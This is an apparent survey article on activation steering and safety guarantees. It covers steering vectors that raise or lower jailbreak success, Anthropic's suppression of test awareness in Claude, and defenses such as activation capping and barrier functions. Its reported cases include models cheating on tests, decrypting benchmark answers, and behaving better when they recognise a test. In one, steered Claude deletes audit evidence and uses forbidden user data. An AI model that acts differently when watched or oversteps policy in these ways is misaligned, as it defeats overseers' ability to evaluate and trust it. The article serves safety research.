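Steering vectors that aren't about refusal can also change how often jailbreaks succeed. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models toward traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. Depending on the trait and the model, the success rate of simple jailbreaks rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that even vectors for producing JSON, a standard data format, substantially increased jailbreak success.

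Li and colleagues traced much of the effect to the steering vectors' overlap with a refusal direction, which they computed by subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. They measured the overlap as cosine similarity. In five of the six models, it explained at least 85 percent of the variation in how vectors changed the success of one type of jailbreak, but in the smallest model it explained 2 percent. Removing the overlapping part from a vector reduced the side effect but did not eliminate it.

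### Does adding the missing test repair the guarantee?

An obvious response is to put jailbreaks into the suite and tune the vector until it passes. Goyal and Daumé warn that such tuning may not carry over to new attacks. In August, Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, put this to the test with a method called CAST. It replaces the steering vector v with

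v* = v − (r·v)r,

where r is a direction of length 1. This removes whatever part of v lies along r. An optimizer searches for the r that best preserves refusals of harmful requests, subject to limits on how much the intended effect may change and how much over-refusal may increase. These limits resemble the clauses of the contract, with a tolerance for each.

Li and Kasneci fitted r on plain harmful requests and three types of jailbreak, then tested it on those and on three other types they had not used for fitting. They used vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, on average and in the worst case.

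| | Qwen 2.5 7B, mean | Worst | Qwen 2.5 14B, mean | Worst | Llama 3.1 8B, mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 43.5 | 9.0 | 20.6 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 63.5 | 26.8 | 59.5 | 12.5 | 51.2 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 61.4 | 18.8 | 35.9 | 10.8 | 51.4 |
| CAST | 15.7 | 29.5 | 7.5 | 20.3 | 2.3 | 8.3 |

The improvement extended to types of jailbreak outside the training set, so the correction did more than shift the weakness to untested attacks. With the corrected vector, both Qwen models were at least as resistant to jailbreaks as they were without steering. Llama's worst-case jailbreak success rate was still nearly twice its unsteered rate, so the edit would fail a contract that allowed no loss of safety.

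CAST lowers the measured failure rate, but Li and Kasneci point out that the optimizer may miss the best solution and may not satisfy its limits exactly. It also uses a proxy for refusal, the probability of words such as "I" and "cannot" in the first four tokens of an answer. A model can open with a disclaimer and then comply. The figures in the table do not depend on this proxy, because a separate judge scored the answers in the evaluation.

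Over-refusal may be a harder case than the three traits Li and Kasneci chose. A vector against over-refusal is supposed to weaken refusals of harmless requests, so the part to keep is close to the part that weakens refusals of harmful ones. Partial orthogonalization is meant to separate the two, but the larger Llama model's jailbreak safety still fell by 0.25.

### Directions that have nothing to do with refusal

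Each new vector needs its own tests, even if its purpose is plainly harmless, because even a random vector can make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) added random vectors to models that had refused all 100 harmful test requests. The rate of harmful compliance rose from zero to between 1 and 13 percent, depending on the model and the prompt. At moderate strength, it averaged 4.6 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and 3.8 percent in Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama's accuracy on MMLU fell by less than 1 percent at that strength, so a check of general specificity would have shown almost no damage.

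Interpretable directions weakened refusal about as often as random ones. Korznikov and colleagues tried 1,000 sparse autoencoder features in the same Llama model, and 817 of them weakened refusal on at least one request. On at least five requests, 353 of the features did so, compared with 387 of 1,000 random directions. Some of the most damaging features had innocuous labels, such as "brand identity". *Rogue Scalpel*, a co-author's later summary, reports harmful compliance of 12.4 percent with a difference-in-means vector for Russian and 0.9 percent with one for Arabic in the same model, though nothing in the labels suggests such a difference.

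These failures are hard to screen for because they depend on the prompt. The most damaging feature caused failures on only 35 of the 100 requests, and a feature that weakened refusal in one category of harm often left it intact in another. If a feature causes failures on five of the 100 requests and a developer tests it on ten of them chosen at random, the developer will see no failures about 58 percent of the time.

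A vector's overlap with the refusal direction doesn't reliably predict damage either. For the 30 most damaging features, the average cosine similarity with that direction was 0.027, which is close to what chance would produce in 4,096 dimensions. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' explanation, but they studied vectors for personality traits and opinions, many of which overlap noticeably with the refusal direction. Checking the overlap could therefore catch some bad vectors before anyone runs the model, but a vector that passes could still be damaging, since those 30 features would pass too.

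A steering vector can also change a model's behavior much more broadly than the vector's source suggests. Earlier research found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found that steering can do the same. They derived a vector from a model fine-tuned on insecure code and added it to the original Qwen3.5-27B. The steered model gave coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories of harm they tested, whereas the unsteered model almost never did.

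This vector came from deliberately harmful training, so the result does not imply that ordinary steering causes misalignment this broad. The severity also varied with model family, model size and layer. It rose with steering strength at first, then fell as the text became incoherent. The spread of the damage matters for a contract because a developer who treated the vector as a change to coding behavior and tested only code would have missed all 16 categories.

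### Limiting the total change

Nobody can list every behavior that steering might change, so another approach is to keep the steered model's whole output close to the original's. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called MISVO. For each prompt, MISVO searches for vectors that increase a reward, such as the share of unit tests that generated code passes, while penalizing changes in next-token probabilities.

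The length of a vector is a poor measure of that change. If a long vector raises every token's score by 5, the probabilities stay the same, because they depend only on differences between scores. MISVO uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when they are identical. For small edits it is approximately

D ≈ ½ Var(δ),

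where δ is the change in each token's score and the variance weights the tokens by their original probabilities. Take two tokens with probability 0.5 each. Raising one score by 1 gives an estimate of 0.125, and the true divergence is 0.111. Raising it by 4 gives an estimate of 2, although the true value is only 0.60, so the formula is unreliable for large edits.

MISVO had the best or joint-best average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task. On the smallest model, Entesari and colleagues also summed the divergence over the tokens of the unsteered model's answers. The sum was 47.5 for MISVO, 162.2 for the same kind of steering without a penalty, and 303.9 for a rival method. They did not test refusals or jailbreaks.

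Their mathematics does contain a guarantee about outputs. MISVO adds its vectors after the last layer, so no later layers can transform them unpredictably. For any prompt and any size of edit, the divergence at each token is at most ½‖δ‖², half the sum of the squared score changes. Adding these limits across all tokens bounds the divergence D for the whole answer. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, then limits how much the chance of any given kind of answer, including a harmful one, can change to √(D/2), and this limit would also apply to jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

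A developer can promise that harmful answers will become at most 10 percentage points more likely only if D is at most 0.02. Once D reaches 2, the formula allows a change of 100 points, which rules nothing out. Entesari and colleagues also tried penalizing the length of the vectors, which lowered the measured divergence to 0.92, still far above 0.02. With that penalty, steering earned a lower reward than generating 256 answers from the unsteered model and keeping the best one.

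## Steering away test awareness in Claude: internal edits as a testing tool

Developers sometimes steer a model only to learn about the unsteered version, with no plan to deploy the steered one. Anthropic does this with Claude because its models often recognize safety tests. Such a test might give the model a job at an invented company, show it emails about an audit that will expose its own misconduct, and give it a chance to delete the files first. Claude's leaving the files alone is evidence of how it would act at a real company only if it would do the same when it believed the situation was real.

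### What a recognized test fails to measure

Recognizing a test can greatly change how a model behaves in it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test that tempts models to cheat, run with and without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57 and 53 percent. The experiment was quick, and peralice calls it tentative, but a developer who ran only the version with the line would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating nearly fivefold.

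Tests of ability have a related problem. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out that it was taking a web-search benchmark and decrypted the answers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, a better cheating detector flagged 11 unintended solutions in one set-up, and correcting for them lowered the score slightly, from 86.81 to 86.57 percent.

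Safety tests can lose much more of their value. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 covers 100 invented scenarios like the one with the audit, which researchers call honeypots. The model took no misaligned actions, meaning harmful or deceptive ones its developer would not want. But in more than 80 percent of its answers, it remarked that the scenario looked like a test, leaving fewer than 20 answers without such a remark. If the scenarios were a random sample, zero misaligned actions in 100 answers would put the true rate below about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence, while zero in 20 would put it only below about 14 percent. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, the model remarked on the test every time.

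Some of the remaining answers may also come from a model that recognized the test without mentioning it. Anthropic looked for signs of this by exaggerating how Sonnet 4.5 differs from its predecessor, Sonnet 4. For each possible next token, the researchers computed

amplified score = new + α(new − old),

where "new" and "old" are the two models' scores. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary Sonnet 4.5, and setting it to 1 doubles the gap between the models. In one scenario the ordinary model went straight into analyzing a board meeting, while the amplified one began by remarking that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it. This suggests that the ordinary scores already contained a trace of recognition, although exaggerating a difference can also produce text that neither model would have written.

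### Fourteen vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic wanted to find out how much Claude's good behavior depended on recognizing that it was being tested. It chose 14 directions that seemed related to this recognition and steered the model away from each one at every token position.

Ten of these directions were sparse autoencoder features. Four had become more active on misalignment tests during training, and their labels include "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety". The researchers found the other six less systematically, for example by looking for features that were active when the model remarked on a test. One of the six is labeled "living in a simulation or dream".

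The other four directions came from contrasting prompts. For one, the researchers took the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario". Each direction came from a single pair of prompts, so the effects of incidental wording were not averaged out.

Anthropic tuned the steering strength by trial and error, aiming for the largest visible effect that didn't seriously damage the text. A classifier then removed transcripts that had turned into nonsense. The table gives the results on three tests.

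| Test | Unsteered answers that remark on a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, every vector significantly reduced remarks about testing, but most raised the rate of misaligned actions to only 1 to 5 percent, or not at all. Without steering, Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11 percent of the honeypots and over 40 percent of the research sabotage prompts. Anthropic therefore concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognizes tests, and that it also behaves better than Sonnet 4 for other reasons.

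The "few percent" on research sabotage is one or a few answers out of 50, which is weak evidence of any change. The honeypot result is stronger, and results from a snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 saved earlier in training support it. Steering removed nearly all remarks about testing from that snapshot's answers and increased misaligned actions more than it did in the final model, sometimes above Sonnet 4's rate.

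### Did the vectors remove only recognition?

Steering in any direction might make a model misbehave if it is strong enough, as Korznikov and colleagues' random vectors did. To check for this, Anthropic also steered along ten random sparse autoencoder features of the same length as the chosen ones. The random features reduced remarks about testing less than the chosen ones did, and they produced no misaligned actions on the honeypots.

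A control with ten features can rule out a common effect but not a rare one. In the Llama model that Korznikov and colleagues tested, roughly 35 percent of features weakened refusal on several requests. If the same share of Claude's features caused misaligned actions, the chance of drawing ten harmless ones would be about 1 percent. If only 10 percent did, that chance would be 35 percent. The control also doesn't match the four contrast vectors, whose lengths Anthropic did not standardize.

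In the audit scenario, unsteered Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete the evidence and did not mention a test. When Anthropic used one of those contrast vectors to steer it away from "undergoing testing" and toward "having a conversation", it worked through its routine tasks and then deleted the files without reasoning about whether it should. The original refusal may have come partly from the model recognizing the test without saying so. Anthropic also considers two other explanations, that the edit put the model into a mode of taking whatever actions were available, or that it simply made the model reason less well.

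A vector might also carry some ethical content along with test recognition, so that removing it weakens both. Anthropic thinks this is less likely, because neither the contrasting prompts nor the texts that activate the features refer to good or bad conduct, but it could not rule this out. Some of Korznikov and colleagues' most damaging features had innocuous labels, which is a reason not to rely on what the prompts and texts appear to be about.

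Results were similar in longer conversations. Anthropic had another model act as an auditor in 50 scenarios, with weaker steering to keep the text coherent. Suppressing either "fake or suspicious content" or the fictional-versus-real vector increased several kinds of concerning behavior. In one scenario, the steered model trained a classifier on user data marked "do not use", even though its output acknowledged that this broke the stated policy. Mostly it went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios rather than pursuing harmful goals of its own. The strongest effects were well outside the range produced by random features, though no setting made Sonnet 4.5 behave worse than Sonnet 4.

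Anthropic also tested, without editing the model, whether the four features that had grown during training could predict which of 1,000 honeypot answers from the earlier snapshot were misaligned. Among answers that did not mention a test, the features predicted misalignment slightly better than chance. This supports the idea that they matter in ordinary operation, but they account for only a small part of the variation. Recognizing a test also need not involve any strategy, since, as Anthropic points out, it might just remind the model of its ethical principles.

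### Later Claude models

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic applied the method to automated audits, misalignment scenarios, tests of deception and sycophancy, and questions about biology. A knowledge test is useful here because a lower score under steering would suggest that the edit had damaged the model, while a higher score would suggest that the unsteered model had been holding back.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, describes both measuring and suppressing the model's unspoken recognition that it is being tested. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, suppressing this recognition again increased misaligned behavior, especially cooperation with human misuse. In the audits of Sonnet 4.5, too, the steered model mostly became more compliant.

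Test recognition has become more common since then. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked on tests significantly more often than earlier models, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as one of its limitations that test awareness may be more widespread than the company believes.

The newest figures come from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, a judge found that internal readouts connected test recognition to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. In November, cheema (2026) objected in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little or no estimate of how recognition changed the behavior, in direction or in size. A transcript counts the same whether recognizing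 the test made the model behave better or worse. Steering experiments can supply the missing estimate if a steered model is a good stand-in for one that has not recognized the test.

### States that no prompt produces

In deployment, the prompt determines a model's activations, but in a steering experiment they also depend on the researcher's edit. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under certain assumptions, almost surely no prompt could have produced the steered activations. They mention the Sonnet 4.5 experiment among the results that this makes harder to interpret.

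A function is surjective if it reaches every point of its target space. The function here maps each prompt to the activation it produces at a chosen layer and token position. Prompts are strings of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so they are countable, meaning that one could in principle list them all, starting with those of one token, then those of two, and so on. Each prompt gives one activation at each position, so the reachable activations are countable too. The space of all possible activations is uncountable, so the function is not surjective, and the activations it reaches take up none of the space's volume.

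Fractions on a number line are a simpler example. They are countable, so adding a random real number to a fraction has zero probability of giving another fraction. The theorem is the corresponding result for adding a random steering vector to activations.

Real steering vectors aren't random, because researchers compute them from the model's own activations. The proof deals with this by treating the model's weights, Θ, as the random quantity. Take two prompts, and let r̃(Θ) be the steered activation on the first and r′(Θ) the natural activation on the second. Define

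g(Θ) = ‖r′(Θ) − r̃(Θ)‖²,

which is zero exactly when the two match. If the network's components are smooth enough, g is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals its own Taylor series. A function like this is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as θ² − 1 is zero at only two points on the whole line. It is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights at which the activations differ, and Mishra and colleagues construct one for any pair of prompts. Because there are only countably many pairs, the exceptional weights still have no volume when taken together, and a random draw has zero probability of hitting them.

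For trained models, the argument relies on an earlier result that a finite number of training steps preserves this kind of property, provided the initial weights came from an ordinary random distribution. For difference-of-means vectors, it also requires at least two prompts in each group. If each group has only one prompt, with activations a and b, the vector is a − b, and adding it to b gives a, which a prompt can produce. Mishra and colleagues show that even a vector designed to force such a match almost surely fails to match at the next token.

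Anthropic's vectors only partly meet these conditions. The four contrast vectors each came from one pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoder features are neither differences of means nor random draws. The difference-of-means theorem doesn't rule out an exact match for these vectors, though one would be a remarkable coincidence.

The theorem also assumes real numbers with unlimited digits, but computers round. An activation with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each can take at most 2 to the power 65,536 values. A model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and prompts of up to 128,000 tokens has about 2 to the power 2 million possible prompts, so many prompts must share an activation after rounding. Counting therefore can't rule out that some prompt reproduces a given steered activation, though it doesn't prove that one does.

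### How far from a real state?

For a test of Claude, the size of the mismatch matters more than its existence. The theorem sets no minimum distance between a steered activation and the nearest one that a real prompt produces. Similarly, almost no point on the number line is a fraction, yet every point has fractions arbitrarily close to it. If the two activations were a millionth of a unit apart, the later layers would usually give nearly the same answer. Even a large difference may not affect the output, as Venkatesh and Kurapath found when they added perpendicular directions to their vectors.

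Only experiments can show how far steered activations are from those a prompt can produce. Mishra and colleagues took steered activations from three models and searched for prompts that would reproduce them. One method tries to recover a prompt token by token from its activations, and the other puts many worked examples before the original prompt. Neither method produced activations close to the steered ones, and the prompts that the first method recovered did not produce the steered answers either. Two search methods can't cover every prompt, but their failures suggest that the gap is large enough to matter.

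Mishra and colleagues are mainly concerned with attacks. If a vector makes a model comply with harmful requests, it doesn't follow that a user who can only type text could get the same result. A developer who suppresses test awareness wants to predict behavior in ordinary use, which is a slightly different problem. Sonnet 4.5's true rate of misbehavior in a real company could be lower than the 8 or 9 percent found in testing if the edit impaired the model's reasoning, or higher if some recognition of the test survived the edit. Anthropic calls for more realistic tests, which would avoid this problem because they wouldn't require editing the activations.

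### When the model reacts to the edit

Two studies of open models give reasons to doubt that the rest of a model stays passive when part of it is steered. Steering experiments usually assume that it does, like the other lines of a sorting function, which do not detect or work around a programmer's change to one line.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned models to report when someone had injected a concept into their activations. The best model detected 95.5 percent of the injected concepts, but the training did not make models better at resisting them. A model could therefore report an injected concept and still let it change its behavior.

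This makes detection less of a problem when steering is used to control a model than when it is used to test one. Ordinary users of Claude can't edit its activations, so a model that detected an edit would have a new reason to conclude that it was being tested, just as the vector was removing the old ones. The models in this study needed special training to detect edits reliably, and the result does not establish that Claude detected them in Anthropic's experiments. A developer could check by asking the steered model whether anything had changed, although a "no" would be weak evidence that it had not detected the edit.

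McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, found that a model's reaction to steering can change the outcome. They steered Llama 3.3 70B toward concepts irrelevant to the question it was answering. Sometimes the model started on the irrelevant subject, broke off, and returned to the question while the steering was still on. In those cases the vector raised h·s by the same amount at every token, so the guarantee about the internal quantity held, but the vector's effect on the text disappeared partway through the answer.

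A check on the opening of an answer would miss a recovery like this. Fan and colleagues' classifier reads only the first six tokens, so it could label an answer as over-steered even if the answer later came back to the point. Recovery also makes it harder to interpret the tests in which steering Claude had no effect. Misaligned actions on the financial crimes test stayed at zero, which Anthropic took as a sign that the good behavior there did not depend on recognizing the test. But they could also have stayed at zero because the later layers counteracted the edit. Some of the vectors did make remarks about testing rarer, which shows that those edits reached the output. The model could still have compensated in its actions alone.

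## Clamping activations and keeping them in a learned safe region

A steering vector guarantees how far an activation moves but not where it ends up, so the same shift can be too much for one activation and too little for another. Several newer methods instead check each activation against a limit and change it only if it is on the wrong side. The limit therefore holds at every token, much like the invariant of the sorting function.

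### A floor on the Assistant Axis

Chat models can play many characters, and some jailbreaks exploit this by asking for one who would comply, such as a broker of inside information. In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked for a direction that measures how far a model has moved from its usual character, the helpful assistant. They listed 275 roles, from editor to ghost, with five system prompts for each. Three open models answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, so each model gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model discarded answers that didn't play the role, and Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over the rest.

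The Assistant Axis at a given layer is another difference of means, the model's average activation in its default character minus its average across the roles. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, gave a similar direction when applied to the role vectors. That direction's cosine similarity to the axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. The consultant and reviewer roles are near the assistant end of the axis, and the bard and ghost roles are near the other end.

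Activation capping puts a floor τ under the activation's position on this axis. If v is the axis scaled to length 1, the edit is

h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

When h·v is at least τ, the minimum is zero and the edit changes nothing. When h·v is 2 below τ, the minimum is −2, so the edit adds 2v, which makes h′·v equal to τ. Apart from rounding, h′·v is therefore at least τ for every prompt, including jailbreaks not yet written.

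To choose τ, Lu and colleagues measured where 912,000 answers fell on the axis and tried four percentiles as floors. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and ability. They report that this floor is close to the average position of the default assistant's answers. If those answers spread evenly around their average, capping changes about half of them, although Anthropic describes capping as a light-touch method that leaves most behavior alone.

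Capping a single layer did little, so Lu and colleagues capped eight of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They tested both models on 1,100 harmful requests combined with persona jailbreaks. Harmful responses fell by nearly 60 percent, with no loss on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In its summary of the same work, Anthropic gives the reduction as roughly 50 percent. Without any defense, these jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model, so a 60 percent reduction still leaves a success rate of 26 to 35 percent. The benefit could also be smaller on new prompts, because they chose the layers and the floor based on scores from these same tests.

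The floor held in every remaining failure. Position on the axis is only loosely related to harm. In another of the paper's experiments, models played a role for one turn and then received a harmful question. Their position during the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, which accounts for about 15 to 27 percent of the variation. The "angel" and "demon" roles are about equally far from the assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

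Capping also helped in conversations without a jailbreak attempt. In one, a simulated user came to believe they had discovered a conscious AI, and Qwen told them, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In what amounts to a regression test for this one known failure, Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping, and the model hedged and stopped encouraging the delusion.

### The smallest correction that satisfies a probe

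The Assistant Axis is calculated from averages, so its calculation doesn't directly separate harmful answers from harmless ones. *LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) instead trains a linear probe at each layer to predict a score for the text, such as its toxicity. The user chooses a range of acceptable scores. When an activation's predicted score falls outside that range, LiSeCo makes the smallest change to the activation that brings the score to the edge of the range.

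Suppose activations have two entries, x and y, and the probe is b(h) = 3x + 4y − 10, with b ≥ 0 on the safe side. At h = (1, 1), b is 3 + 4 − 10 = −3. The quickest way to increase b is to move in the direction of its weights, (3, 4). A step of c times (3, 4) raises b by 25c, so c has to be 3/25 = 0.12, and the correction is (0.36, 0.48). The new activation, (1.36, 1.48), is exactly on the boundary. The correction has length 0.6, whereas changing y alone would take a step of 0.75. For any linear probe with weights w, the formula is

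θ = −b(h) w / ‖w‖²

when b(h) is negative, and zero otherwise. Activation capping with v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 2 would make the identical edit, so the two methods differ mainly in where they get the boundary.

Cheng and Amo Alonso use "control" only for methods that guarantee the activation ends up in a specified set, and "steering" for those that only push it in a direction. They tested LiSeCo on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The edited activations scored inside the chosen range, as the formula guarantees. With stricter limits, the models produced toxic and negative text less often, but even the strictest limits did not eliminate it.

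Getting Llama and Mistral to continue English text in Spanish worked almost perfectly on sentences like those used to train the probe. When Cheng and Amo Alonso tried poems, European Parliament proceedings and code, both models still scored at least 0.89 on average, where 1 means a language classifier was certain the output was Spanish. Gemma scored 0.91 on sentences like the training ones, 0.61 on the proceedings and 0.29 on code.

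Gemma often wrote in another Romance language, such as French or Portuguese. The probe was trained only on English and Spanish sentences, so its training did not require it to separate Spanish from Portuguese. By construction, Gemma's activations satisfied the probe at every controlled layer, even when it wrote in the wrong language.

### Many boundaries and a rule from robotics

A single flat boundary may be too simple for a property like safety. SaP (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) requires an activation to satisfy many linear constraints at once, so the safe region is a polytope, a region with flat faces. The nearest point of a polytope with many faces has no simple formula, so SaP searches for a suitable point by gradient descent whenever a token's activation violates a constraint. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) ran SaP with 30 faces and 100 search steps as a comparison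 for its own method, BarrierSteer. The search penalizes violations instead of forbidding them, so it can stop at a point still outside the polytope.

BarrierSteer relies on control barrier functions, which engineers use to keep robots and other machines within safe limits. Suppose b is a robot's distance from a wall, so that b ≥ 0 is safe. The robot must obey

db/dt ≥ −αb,

where α is a positive constant. If α is 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 meters per second when it is 4 meters away, and at 0.5 meters per second when it is 1 meter away. At the wall it may not move any closer. Under this rule, the distance never drops below b₀e^(−αt), where b₀ is the starting distance, so a robot that starts on the safe side stays there. This property is called forward invariance. The argument resembles the proof of the sorting function's invariant. If b starts out negative, the same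 rule makes the violation shrink at least exponentially.

Engineers usually know b in advance, but Tran and colleagues have to learn it from examples. They use four small neural networks that each take the activation at layer 20 as input and output a number. The activation counts as safe if none of the four outputs is negative. Because the networks are nonlinear, the boundary of the safe region can curve. The training data for each language model contain about 2.75 million activations from its answers to 320 kinds of harmful request under nine attack methods.

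To enforce several barriers at once, BarrierSteer merges them into one function,

B = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κb₁) + e^(−κb₂) + …),

where κ controls how closely B follows the smallest of the barriers. With κ = 1 and barrier values of 1 and 2, B is about 0.69, slightly below the smaller value. B is always below every individual barrier, so keeping B at zero or above satisfies them all.

### How one correction works

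A robot moves continuously, but a language model's activation jumps from one token to the next. BarrierSteer treats the jump from the previous activation, g, to the new one, h, as a movement that it can redirect. If h violates a barrier, the method looks for the movement u closest to the original h − g that satisfies

∇b(h)·u + αb(h) ≥ 0.

Here ∇b is the gradient, which points in the direction where b rises fastest. The corrected activation is g + u.

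In an example with the earlier boundary, b = 3x + 4y − 10, and α = 0.1, the previous activation is (1, 1), where b is −3, and the new one is (1, 0.5), where b is −5. The condition requires only that the movement from the previous activation raise b by 0.5. The movement closest to the original that does this is (0.3, −0.1), which leads to (1.3, 0.9), where b is −2.5. This is closer to the safe region but still outside it, whereas LiSeCo would have put the activation on the boundary in one step.

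With a curved boundary, a correction can even move an activation out of the safe region. Suppose the region runs from −1 to 1 on a line, with b(h) = 1 − h² and α = 1. If the previous activation was −0.9 and the new one is 1.2, the gradient at 1.2 points left and the condition gives u ≈ −0.18. The method adds u to the previous activation, which gives −1.08, outside the region on the other side.

The theorem in *Barrier Steering* excludes such cases by assuming that the one-step model is a good local approximation. Under that assumption, the merged safe region is forward invariant. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that a single update may leave the activation outside that region. In exchange, their formula is fast to compute, adding 2.4 milliseconds to each steered token, compared with 191 for SaP.

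### Known attacks and an attack on the defense

Tran and colleagues tested the method on 80 kinds of harmful request held out of training, using the same nine attack methods. They also used an adaptive attack, which searches for prompts that work against the defended model. The table gives percentages for the undefended model, SaP and BarrierSteer, in that order. The last column is accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

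| Model | Nine known attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Mathematics correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5 / 8.0 / 0.0 | 70 / 67 / 53 | 74 / 74 / 74 |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2 / 23.9 / 0.8 | 74 / 70 / 20 | 64 / 65 / 63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 / 6.9 / 1.3 | 72 / 76 / 2 | 21 / 21 / 21 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9 / 5.4 / 0.7 | 62 / 63 / 25 | 25 / 13 / 13 |

BarrierSteer stopped nearly all the known attacks, and refusals of harmless requests rose by at most 4 percentage points. Gemma had a perfect score on the known attacks, but the adaptive attack still succeeded against it about half the time, with a standard deviation of 23 points between training runs. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, barely changed, but Qwen's accuracy in mathematics fell by about half.

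The results also depend on the steering strength α. Tran and colleagues say they used 0.01 in these experiments, but their figures for every model except Qwen match those they report elsewhere for 0.1. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded against Gemma 73 percent of the time, slightly more often than with no defense. On Qwen, raising α to 1 cut the attack's success rate to 3 percent, but the model then refused 77 percent of harmless test requests.

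### From a safe activation to safe text

All these guarantees are about activations, but users care about text. Suppose 1,000 jailbreak attempts on an undefended model put 600 activations outside the learned region and 400 inside, and eight of those 400, or 2 percent, produce harmful answers. A defense that keeps every activation inside the region would move the other 600 into it, and those might produce harmful answers at a higher rate. If 100 of them still do, the total is 108 harmful answers in 1,000 attempts, or about 11 percent. Even with a perfect proof that no activation is outside the region, developers would have to measure the harmful rate by testing the defended model.

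Some of the error comes from the labels. Tran and colleagues used a classifier from HarmBench, a standard set of safety tests, to decide which answers were harmful. They gave every activation in an answer the label of the whole answer, so a polite opening phrase counts as unsafe if harmful instructions follow it. They then scored the defended models with the same classifier. If it misses some type of harm, those answers count as safe in both training and testing, and the attack success rate can be zero even if the model still produces them. Cheng and Amo Alonso also used a single toxicity scorer for both labeling and testing.

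The probe adds its own errors. On ordinary text, LiSeCo's probes were about 90 percent accurate for toxicity and 80 percent for sentiment. Those accuracies may not apply to edited activations, which may be unlike any that ordinary text produces, as the searches by Mishra and colleagues suggest. LiSeCo also places each corrected activation at the edge of the permitted range, where a small error in the boundary matters most. An attacker who can query the defended model can search for prompts that exploit these errors.

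After the edit, the remaining layers still have to turn the activation into text. Llama 2 7B has 12 more layers after layer 20, and then it samples a token. Cheng and Amo Alonso work out what would be needed for control of the activation to become control of the text. If R stands for everything the model does after the edited layer, and a is the function that scores the resulting text, the probe f has to satisfy

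f(h) = a(R(h))

for every possible activation h. A linear probe would have to reproduce the combined effect of all the later layers and the scorer, everywhere in the space. They acknowledge that this rarely holds. Safety alone needs only half of the condition, namely that every activation the probe accepts leads to acceptable text. The probe could then reject many harmless activations without breaking the guarantee. But even this weaker condition covers every point in the region, and the training examples cover only some of them.

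### The case for a conditional guarantee

Nosrati and colleagues hope that control theory can help make language models as trustworthy as electromechanical systems. Engineers of those systems also rely on assumptions, such as how much friction or sensor error to expect, and their guarantees are still useful. However, a robot's operators care directly about its distance from a wall, whereas a learned barrier is a proxy for what people care about in text.

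Tran and colleagues accept this difference. They say BarrierSteer does not give a worst-case guarantee, because that would require a barrier that matches the safety of the text for all prompts and answers. Their guarantee depends on the learned barriers capturing the intended property. They argue that an approximate region is still worth enforcing, because classifiers that use internal activations already work well enough for production safety systems. A developer can also train a barrier for a newly discovered harm and add it to the others without retraining the model.

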